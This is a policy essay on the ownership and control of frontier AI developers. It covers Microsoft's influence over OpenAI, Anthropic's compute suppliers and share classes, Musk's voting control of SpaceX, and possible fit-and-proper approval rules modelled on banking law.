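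In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would own about 27% of it. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. Microsoft kept its exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API. Its rights to OpenAI's models were extended to 2032 and now included models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI).

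### Why the CMA found influence but not control

British merger law recognises two levels of control above material influence. An investor has de facto control if it can determine a company's policy, not just affect it, and legal control if it has a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. The CMA can review a move from one level to the next.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its investigation of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without this support. But Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign. The CMA therefore considered that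 Microsoft had influenced events but had not driven them.

The CMA then looked at three sources of power:

- **Money.** Microsoft was the largest investor and had used that position to influence OpenAI's commercial policy. But it had no seat on the board, and OpenAI had since raised money from others.
- **Compute.** Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its supply of compute. The January 2025 changes reduced this power but did not end it.
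- **Intellectual property.** In 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, apparently with Microsoft's acceptance.

On 5 March 2025 the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence since 2019. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control, but later gave examples of how Microsoft used its leverage.

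The CMA had no merger to review because the level of control had not changed. It also could not review the influence Microsoft gained in 2019, because the deadline had passed. The CMA had not thought the investment worth investigating at the time, since OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. A supplier that gains influence over a small developer can therefore keep that influence as the developer becomes important, much as a founder can.

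TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes critics who suggested that government pressure to promote growth had guided the CMA. The published reasoning doesn't prove or disprove that, partly because the CMA removed many key passages at the companies' request. The decision depends heavily on contract changes announced only six weeks earlier. The CMA asked whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI at the time of the decision, so it never ruled on whether Microsoft had controlled it in 2023 or 2024.

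### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's IPO filings describe its largest cloud contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the contракt minimums, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the other terms.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
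| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a similar breach, though it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | With 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes the first three minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity. If it moved its work from Google to a new supplier, it might have to pay both.

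Google and Amazon also finance Anthropic. In March 2026 Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of non-voting shares and to provide up to $20 billion more on request. That money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue and on conditions in its compute contracts with other companies. Amazon bought $5 billion of the same shares under an April agreement. It will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones under its contracts with Amazon, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep buying from Amazon.

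The agreements cap Google's ownership of Anthropic at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, but Zinner notes that each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps offer Anthropic little protection against an investor that wants more shares. EconoTimes reported a projected stake of 14.7% for Amazon, which would exceed its cap unless the two figures count shares differently.

Nvidia has a different kind of leverage because it makes the chips that many cloud companies rent out. FTC staff noted that Nvidia's CUDA software worked only with Nvidia's chips, so developers that relied on it could not easily switch. Nvidia took part in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. That November it said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion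 of Microsoft's cloud capacity, which runs on Nvidia's chips. Much of the money Nvidia invests this way can come back through chip sales.

### Renting from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic began renting computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the rival Grok models. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, with 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*.

Anthropic was badly short of compute. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter, against the tenfold growth the company had planned for. SpaceX offered Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Under the first contract, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end it on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's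 filing as quoted by Willison (2026).

The companies then enlarged the arrangement. Anthropic expects the monthly bill to reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. From early 2027 either side can again end the contracts with 90 days' notice. Musk could therefore take a large amount of computing power away from a competitor without buying a share in it. He could also threaten to do so when asking for something else, though there is no public evidence that he has.

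Carrying out the threat would be expensive for SpaceX. In the third quarter, it earned $5.03 billion, or 34.5% of its revenue, from a customer its filings call "Customer B". *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that this customer was Anthropic. SpaceX would need to replace that income or use the freed capacity profitably itself. But no other shareholder could outvote Musk if he decided to accept the loss.

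### Applying the Federal Reserve's test to SpaceX

Under the Federal Reserve's 2020 rule, an investor is presumed to control a bank if their business together reaches a set share of the bank's revenues or expenses, which ranges from 2% to 10% depending on the investor's share of the votes.

The following estimate treats Anthropic as the bank and SpaceX as the investor. It uses third-quarter figures from Cape Fear Advisors and assumes that Customer B is Anthropic.

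- Anthropic's revenue: $16.956 billion
- Anthropic's operating loss: $0.567 billion
- Anthropic's total operating expenses: 16.956 + 0.567 = $17.523 billion
- Estimated payments to SpaceX: $5.028 billion
- SpaceX's share of expenses: 5.028 / 17.523 = **28.7%**

A full year's figures would be better, but the contract began only in May. The result is so far above the limits that a moderate error would not matter.

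Yet the Fed's rule would not presume that SpaceX controlled Anthropic, because it sets no limit on business with an investor that has less than 5% of the votes. Zinner names Google, Amazon and Microsoft as shareholders in Anthropic, but not SpaceX. If SpaceX bought 5% of the votes, the rule would presume control because of the same contract.

Google and Amazon might escape too, since their shares generally carry no votes. But those shares usually gain votes when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the Fed might count them as voting shares. An investor with a stake of 10% to 15% would then be limited to 5% of Anthropic's expenses, or about $876 million a quarter. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, of which about $4.8 billion went to suppliers other than SpaceX. For illustration, if Google and Amazon had split that $4.8 billion equally, each would have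 received nearly 14% of Anthropic's expenses.

### Whether every large supplier would be a controller

Congress could close the gap by applying a spending limit even to suppliers that hold no shares. One objection is that nearly every large supplier would then count as a controller. Compute made up 56% of Anthropic's expenses in the third quarter, so Anthropic would need at least six equal-sized compute suppliers to keep each below 10%, and at least 12 to keep each below 5%. The Fed designed its limits for banks, whose suppliers rarely account for so much of their spending.

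A supplier's share of a developer's spending is also a poor measure of its power over the developer. A developer may spend much more on capacity that several other companies could provide than on a chip it can't do without.

One reply to concern about suppliers is that a developer with several competing suppliers does not have to obey any of them. The British decision partly supports this, since OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft once it could buy compute elsewhere. Anthropic has contracts with at least four large suppliers. It also had about $131 billion on hand when it filed for its listing, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to set up its own data centres.

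But competition helps only if another supplier has spare capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic already had Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers, and it still had to turn to SpaceX, a rival. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic's longer-term compute commitments to cost about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027, or $3.8 billion a month. The $3.1 billion a month for SpaceX's capacity would be about 45% of the combined bill. SpaceX's share of the computing power would be smaller, because short-term capacity costs more, but Anthropic could hardly replace it in 90 days, though it could hope to over several years.

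A regulator could therefore use a spending threshold to decide which suppliers to examine, without presuming that they have control. It would then ask, as the CMA did, how much the developer depends on the supplier and whether the supplier can use that dependence to change the developer's decisions. This would be less predictable than the Fed's table, and companies would again need lawyers to estimate what would count as control.

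Vetting may also be the wrong remedy for a supplier. Musk could still end the contract with Anthropic after a regulator found him fit to supply it, and finding him unfit could cut off the compute that the regulator wanted to protect. Requiring major suppliers to give a year's notice before withdrawing capacity would address the risk of sudden withdrawal more directly. The developer could keep its own right to leave after 90 days, although suppliers would probably charge more for such one-sided terms.

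## Why change-in-control review misses founders and insiders

Elon Musk can withdraw much of Anthropic's computing power because he controls SpaceX, and he has never needed a regulator's approval to control an AI developer. Change-in-control approval applies only when someone acquires control, which leaves several gaps:

1. A founder acquires nothing. Someone who starts a developer and keeps most of its votes never makes the purchase that would prompt a review.
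2. New laws often exempt existing owners, as Congress did for people who already controlled a bank in March 1979. Vetting the owners of some 14,000 banks at once would have been a huge task, but vetting those of five to ten AI developers would not.
3. A company can sell a large part of itself without any transfer of control if the same person stays in charge.
4. An owner who passes a review can become unfit later, or the company can grow into something that the regulator never considered.
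5. Executives can run a company without owning any of its votes.
6. American investment screening covers only foreigners. Musk was born in South Africa but is a US citizen, so CFIUS can't review his purchases.

### Elon Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX has two classes of voting shares. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. The table uses the share counts for 1 May 2026 from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed shortly before its stock market listing.

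| | Musk | All shareholders, including Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 849,494,440 | 6,932,508,000 |
| Class B shares | 5,569,053,075 | 5,952,790,410 |
| Votes (Class A + 10 × Class B) | 56,540,025,190 | 66,460,412,100 |

Musk therefore had 56.54 / 66.46 = 85.1% of the votes. SpaceX's planned sale of new shares to the public would reduce this only to 84.4%. Both figures count 350 million Class B shares that Musk could get by exercising options. The 82.4% on the prospectus's cover appears to leave those options out and to use a slightly different count of the other shares.

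Musk can already vote about 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has not yet earned. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the board granted him a billion of them in January 2026. He will own that billion outright only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend partly on building very large data centres in space.

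These awards carry almost a fifth of all the votes. Without them and the options, Musk would have had about 79% of the votes after the offering, the figure Fortune (2026) gave, alongside 42% of the equity. A rule that covered only purchases would miss the awards, but one that covered any increase in votes would catch them unless it exempted people who already had control.

SpaceX's charter also lets only Class B shareholders remove Musk as a director, chief executive or chairman. He holds 93.6% of that class, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

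The same charter makes it very hard for a hostile buyer to take over SpaceX. A Class B share generally turns into an ordinary one-vote share when its holder sells it or pledges it for a loan, so neither a buyer nor a lender can get Musk's extra votes. After the offering, someone who bought every Class A share that Musk doesn't own would have about 10% of the votes. But transfers to family members and certain trusts are exempt, so Musk's heirs could take control without buying anything.

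### The merger with xAI

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, which had bought the social network X the year before. SpaceX's accounts treat both deals as transactions between "entities under common control". The acquisition made SpaceX a frontier AI developer and made xAI part of a company that launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network, but Musk was in charge of all the businesses before and after.

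SpaceX needs FCC licences for Starlink, but the merger with xAI did not change who controls SpaceX. The FCC therefore had no transfer of control to review, and no reason to consider whether the owner of a satellite network should also own an AI developer. It could not have considered xAI when it first authorised the Starlink network in 2018, because xAI did not exist yet.

If SpaceX had bought Anthropic instead, Musk would have been a new controller, and a law like the bank statute would have required him to file a notice. Such a law would therefore let him combine companies he already controlled without review, however powerful the result, but would review him if he bought a small rival.

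### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's structure is more complicated. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
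| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, with a single share | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

Bank law would probably treat the founders' company as a controller because it has more than 25% of the general votes, and the trust as another because it chooses most of the board. The founders also elect the remaining directors.

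Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a majority of the founders decides how to use the Class F share. If no majority agrees, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. So no single founder can use the share alone, but a few founders could gain more say over it if the others left.

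The founders' control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg says that each has about 240 million Class A shares and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies that the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company but still more than half the general votes.

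Unlike Musk, Anthropic's founders gained their voting control recently. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the change. The founders did not buy this control. In the listing that followed, investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), and got no control for the roughly $93.5 billion they paid.

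A law that covered every way of acquiring votes and treated the seven founders as acting in concert would have required them to get approval before receiving the Class F share. But if Congress passed such a law now and copied the 1979 exemption, founders elsewhere would have a reason to arrange their own special shares before the law took effect.

Control of the trust can change even less visibly. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes its trustees as experts in AI and ethics. The trust has five seats. In late October one was empty, and two of the four trustees, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, had joined since June. The trust keeps its single share when trustees join or leave, so a review triggered by share transfers could miss a complete turnover of the people who choose Anthropic's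 board.

Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders leave. Employees can in principle check the founders, but the founders run the company that hires, pays and promotes them.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Their power came from their board seats, not from shares, and Microsoft and the other investors had no votes to stop them.

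Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI, and after his dismissal he had no formal power there. But more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

Under a definition as broad as the SEC's, control of OpenAI arguably changed during those five days, when most of its board changed. The Change in Bank Control Act would not have applied, because nobody acquired voting stock. A sixty-day review would also have been far too slow.

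The directors' legal right to dismiss Altman was of little use if dismissing him would destroy the company. Anthropic's board could face the same problem if it dismissed Dario Amodei and enough staff wanted to follow him. A regulator that examined only votes and board seats would overestimate the directors' power in such a company and underestimate a popular chief executive's.

### The case for founder control

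Technology companies usually defend super-voting shares as a way for founders to pursue a long-term vision, as Fortune (2026) noted when SpaceX was considering them. For an AI developer, the argument is reasonable to a point. Suppose its managers want to delay a model for three months of safety tests, which would lose several billion dollars in sales. If ordinary shareholders hold most of the votes, they can replace the managers with people who will release the model at once. Founders who hold most of the votes can block that and let the tests go ahead.

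Founder control also keeps out hostile buyers. SpaceX argues in its prospectus that its takeover defences encourage potential buyers to negotiate with the company first. Unwanted bids do happen. In 2025 OpenAI's board turned down one from a group led by Musk.

Companies with several share classes have also done well for investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with more than one share class outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points, whereas single-class companies fell 2.4 points short. But founders of unusually promising companies can more easily insist on extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the higher returns. High returns also don't show whether a founder can safely be trusted with a powerful model.

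Investors' main complaint is that they bear most of the financial risk but cannot hold the founder to account. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) argues that even people who think highly of Musk's abilities should worry about removing the constraints on him. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected in a letter to SpaceX that the Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Musk could therefore sell most of his stake and still choose most of the board.

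SpaceX's bylaws also make it hard for shareholders to put proposals to a vote. On most subjects, a shareholder must hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares for six months, and must then ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. Shareholders other than Musk together hold about 16% of the votes, so the proposer has to ask Musk.

A one-share, one-vote rule would not solve the problem at SpaceX. If every Class B share had carried a single vote after the offering, Musk would still have had about 46% of the votes, or about 40% without the awards he hasn't yet earned. That would probably be enough to win most elections, because many small shareholders don't vote.

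Shareholders' interests also differ from the public's. Shareholders might dismiss a reckless founder who was losing money, but they might equally dismiss a careful one who was giving up profits. Taking power from founders would therefore protect the public only if the people who received it were more careful. The better argument for outside review is that the founder may become dangerous and super-voting shares can prevent anyone inside the company from intervening.

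### Continuing tests

A test like Nevada's would apply to Musk without a purchase to trigger it. He would have to prove his suitability both as controlling shareholder and as chief executive. The test would also apply to Altman as a chief executive, whether or not he owned shares.

Removing an unsuitable owner from a company as large as SpaceX would be much harder than finding him unsuitable. Nevada can require a casino company to buy the owner's shares for cash, but SpaceX expected to raise only about $75 billion from its offering, and the shares Musk already owned outright were worth about $643 billion at the planned price of $135 per share. A regulator would therefore have to let him sell gradually and suspend his votes in the meantime. Musk could also use his complete control of the company to fight removal, whereas Steve Wynn, who held about 12% of his company, could not have stayed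 on against the board's wishes.

The remedy would be cheaper at Anthropic. The Class F share carries no claim on profits, so the company could cancel it without buying out anyone's investment, though the founders might argue that control itself is worth something. If only one founder proved unfit, the regulator could order that person to leave the founders' company, and the other six could still vote the share. The regulator would also have to vet the trustees, who have great influence but own nothing.

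### Periodic renewal

Renewing licences every eight years, as broadcasters do, would be too infrequent for AI developers, since neither Anthropic nor xAI existed eight years ago. A two-year term would be more useful, but developers would then spend much of their time preparing for the next review, and would always have a reason to please whichever administration was going to conduct it.

The FCC already has some opportunity to examine Musk when SpaceX's licences come up for renewal. But a founder could misuse an AI model without doing anything that counts under the agency's character policy.

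Refusing to renew a developer's licence would shut down the whole company, not just remove its founder. A regulator would probably hesitate to do that to a company with millions of customers. The regulator would need the option of renewing the licence on condition that the founder left, much as New Jersey licensed Playboy's partner without Playboy. At SpaceX, this would work only if Musk accepted the condition or the regulator was prepared to close the AI business.

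### Removing and banning insiders

Bank regulators have a power aimed at individuals. Section 8(e) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act lets them remove a bank's directors, officers, employees and controlling shareholders, and ban them from the industry. The agency generally has to prove three things:

- misconduct, such as breaking the law, following an unsafe banking practice or breaching a fiduciary duty
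- actual or probable damage to the bank, harm to its depositors' interests, or a gain for the person responsible
- personal dishonesty, or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety

The accused can have a hearing and then appeal to a federal court. If the bank or its depositors need protection sooner, the agency can suspend the person while the case continues. A ban normally covers every insured bank and forbids the person to vote for a bank's directors, but it does not force them to sell their shares.

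The Federal Reserve used this power against Ghaith Pharaon, a Saudi businessman who had secretly bought a Californian bank on behalf of BCCI. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ban in 1998, more than a decade after the purchase and years after BCCI collapsed.

For AI developers, Congress would have to rewrite the second requirement to count harm to the public. Bank regulators look for harm to the bank or its depositors, but a founder who gave a political ally secret access to a powerful model might make the company richer and hurt only outsiders. Even with that change, the regulator would need evidence of misconduct, so the power would not stop a founder whose plans were still private.

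The ban would also have to cover the whole industry, including new companies. If Altman had been banned only from OpenAI in 2023, he could have taken Microsoft's offer and brought most of the staff with him. If new companies were exempt, a banned founder with enough money could start one.

At SpaceX, a ban would stop Musk from voting for directors but would not assign his votes to anyone else. The other Class B shareholders, who own less than 7% of that class, could then choose most of the board. Congress could instead let a court appoint someone to vote Musk's shares, much as a court ordered a receiver for Jupiter Systems. If the government chose that person itself, it would gain a large say in running a frontier AI developer, and a president who wanted to control the company would have a reason to declare its founder unfit.

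## Ownership disclosure and approval rules for AI developers, 2025 and 2026

A regulator has to know who controls an AI developer before it can vet those people. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to name some of their owners, but it doesn't let the state reject any of them.

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer must have an up-to-date disclosure statement on file, and pay its share of the regulator's costs, before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model in the state. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's frontier AI law has no such requirement.

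A private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer has to list only owners with 50% or more. The statement lasts two years, but the developer must renew it sooner if a frontier model changes owner or anything else it reported changes materially. The section doesn't require notice before a sale, so New York may learn of a new owner only after the sale.

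The statements go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office had opened registration by mid-November 2026, when the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law.

The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. Anthropic took in about $1,000 every half second in the third quarter of 2026. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says these larger penalties also cover a failure to file.

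Section 1428 gives the office no power to reject a statement because of the owners it names. A developer wholly owned by a convicted fraudster would comply by naming the fraudster. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the section is unclear about whether the list should include their owners.

### What New York loses when a developer goes public

Anthropic and SpaceX are now listed companies, so the 50% threshold will apply to them. It is unclear from the section whether a 50% "interest" means votes or equity. Elon Musk has about 84% of SpaceX's votes but about 42% of its equity, and the company through which Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general votes has no claim on profits. If New York counts equity, neither Musk nor the founders' company will appear in the disclosures.

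Amazon and Google, which each own roughly 14% of Anthropic, won't appear under either reading. If Anthropic had stayed private, it would have had to name both, and probably also FTX, which bought nearly 8% of the company in 2022.

Lawmakers may have reasoned, mostly correctly, that securities law already makes listed companies reveal their main shareholders. The two companies' stock market filings disclose far more about control than section 1428 requires. But those filings are meant for investors, who rarely need to know who owns or controls a foreign fund. The new office can write additional reporting rules, so it might be able to ask for that information.

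### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Charity law has provided the closest thing to official approval of a frontier developer's ownership. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware with charitable assets in California, and each state's attorney general protects the public's interest in such assets. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

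OpenAI at first wanted to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and worked with her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI changed its plan, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object to the restructuring. Their main conditions were:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
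- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one other director of the nonprofit must also stay off the company's board.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires something close to a change-in-control notice. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change of mission, a reduction in its power to appoint directors or a move out of California. An incomplete notice doesn't count. The nonprofit must also pay for any experts the attorney general hires.

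Bank law is similar, but a bank regulator has 60 days to decide and can refuse. The memorandum gives California no veto, so Bonta would have to go to court to stop a sale. The campaign Not For Private Gain reminded OpenAI that Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

None of the published conditions concerns the honesty or record of Sam Altman or the directors. California's notice rule also does not cover changes to the nonprofit's board. New people could take over that board, and gain the power to choose OpenAI's directors, without triggering the 21 days' notice.

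Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory", saying it had never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's directors did dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, so the episode does little to refute Weissman.

The attorneys general had this leverage only because OpenAI began as a charity. They could not have used it on SpaceX or Anthropic.

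### The shortage of proposals to vet owners

Few proposals would vet the people who own or run AI developers. The best-known licensing and oversight plans deal with models and safety practices.

In 2023 Altman asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI work above a certain capability level and could withdraw the licence from a developer that broke safety standards. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, objected in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that licences tend to enrich the companies that already have them. He wrote that FCC licences meant to protect the public had come to protect broadcasters' business interests.

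Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the whole company but leave open what the rules should require, so Congress could add an owner test to their scheme. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, comes slightly closer to an owner test. Each developer would name an officer responsible for its safety framework, and a standing team of federal examiners would monitor the company, as Federal Reserve teams do at the largest banks. But the examiners would test models and inspect safety practices rather than judge the fitness of the officer or the shareholders.

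### An approval rule made from existing parts

A law for AI developers could borrow most of its provisions from existing rules for owners of other critical firms. The version below is an illustration, and Congress might well set different thresholds.

| Part | Rule | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Gaining 10%, 25% or 50% of the votes, a third of the equity, the power to choose most directors, or most of the developer's assets. Existing controllers must apply within a year. | Bank law, without its 1979 exemption, and CFIUS rules on assets |
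| Persons covered | The controller, anyone behind or acting with them, and the chief executive. The regulator may also examine any supplier that receives 10% of the developer's spending. | Bank and casino law |
| Standard | Refusal only for lying to the regulator, a serious criminal conviction, undocumented funds or acting secretly for someone else | The FCC's 1986 policy and Federal Reserve refusals |
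| Deadline | 60 days, or 180 at most | Change in Bank Control Act |
| Appeal | Written reasons, a hearing, then a federal appeals court | Change in Bank Control Act |
| Remedy | Conditions, or suspension of votes and a gradual sale, with a court choosing who votes the shares meanwhile | CFIUS, Nevada and the Jupiter Systems case |

As in Nevada, the regulator could reopen an approval if one of the four grounds for refusal arose later.

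### Musk's bid for OpenAI

In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI, which the board unanimously rejected. *'OpenAI is not for sale'* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025) describes the target as the nonprofit that controls the company, while *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk's lawyer sent to OpenAI* (Mathews, 2025) describes it as OpenAI's operating assets.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so a rule based only on shareholdings would not have covered this purchase. The model rule would cover it whether it is described as gaining the power to choose directors or as buying a developer's assets, because the rule includes both.

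The most useful part of the review would have been the questions about the bidders' money. The bidders included Musk's company xAI, in which state funds from Qatar and Oman had invested two months earlier, and the regulator could have asked what rights those funds had. But if the bidders had documented the sources of their money and answered truthfully, the regulator would probably have had to approve Musk. The competition agencies would have been responsible for deciding whether one person should own both xAI and OpenAI.

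According to The Star's *OpenAI board rejects Musk's $97.4 billion offer* (2025), the group also said it would withdraw if OpenAI dropped its plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI's board replied that the offer was "in fact not a bid at all". A regulator could waste months reviewing an offer that was a bargaining move, so the 60 days should start only when buyer and seller have an agreement.

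### A state fund, a supplier and a founder

A passive state fund would rarely reach the thresholds. At Anthropic's peak value on its listing day, 10% of its equity would have cost about $200 billion, four times what Abu Dhabi's MGX had raised. Even a fund that reached 10% of the votes would pass if it was open about its owner and its money. Congress could add foreign government ownership as a ground for refusal or cap the combined stake of all state funds, but it would first have to decide how much Gulf investment developers should turn down.

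A supplier might come under review if it owns part of a developer. Microsoft, for example, got about 27% of OpenAI in the restructuring, and that stake alone would trigger a review if the shares counted as voting shares. The regulator would have no ground to refuse Microsoft, but it could examine the contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verified arrival of AGI, whichever came first. As a condition of approval, the regulator could limit who at Microsoft saw those methods.

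The regulator could also examine SpaceX, which has no known stake in Anthropic, because it probably receives well over 10% of Anthropic's spending. Whatever the regulator thought of Musk, the useful condition would be to require SpaceX to give longer notice before withdrawing computing power.

A sitting founder would have to apply for approval within a year, which the laws on purchases never require. Musk and the seven Anthropic founders would have to answer questions and would lose their votes if they lied. But a founder with a clean record would pass, however much power the company's share structure gave them. If the regulator refused someone like Musk, it would have to defend the decision in court against one of the richest people in the world. He would presumably keep running the company in the meantime unless a judge suspended him.

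### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The main objection to any such rule is that a government could use it to choose friendly owners. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon makes that fear concrete, although the dispute was about contracts, not ownership.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models without restrictions.

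Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth ordered the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under the statute. The Pentagon prepared its official justification, a four-page memorandum, one business day after Hegseth's instruction. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum told Anthropic that the two sides were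 "very close" to a new contract.

The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had already reviewed Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Judge Lin found that the government still relied on only one concern specific to Anthropic, a loss of "trust" that it blamed partly on the company's statements to the press. A fit-and-proper test is also a judgment about trust, and officials could use a vague test to demand a new chief executive.

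On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This concern has some merit, since an army needs to know that its software will work. But the Pentagon could have met that need by choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do.

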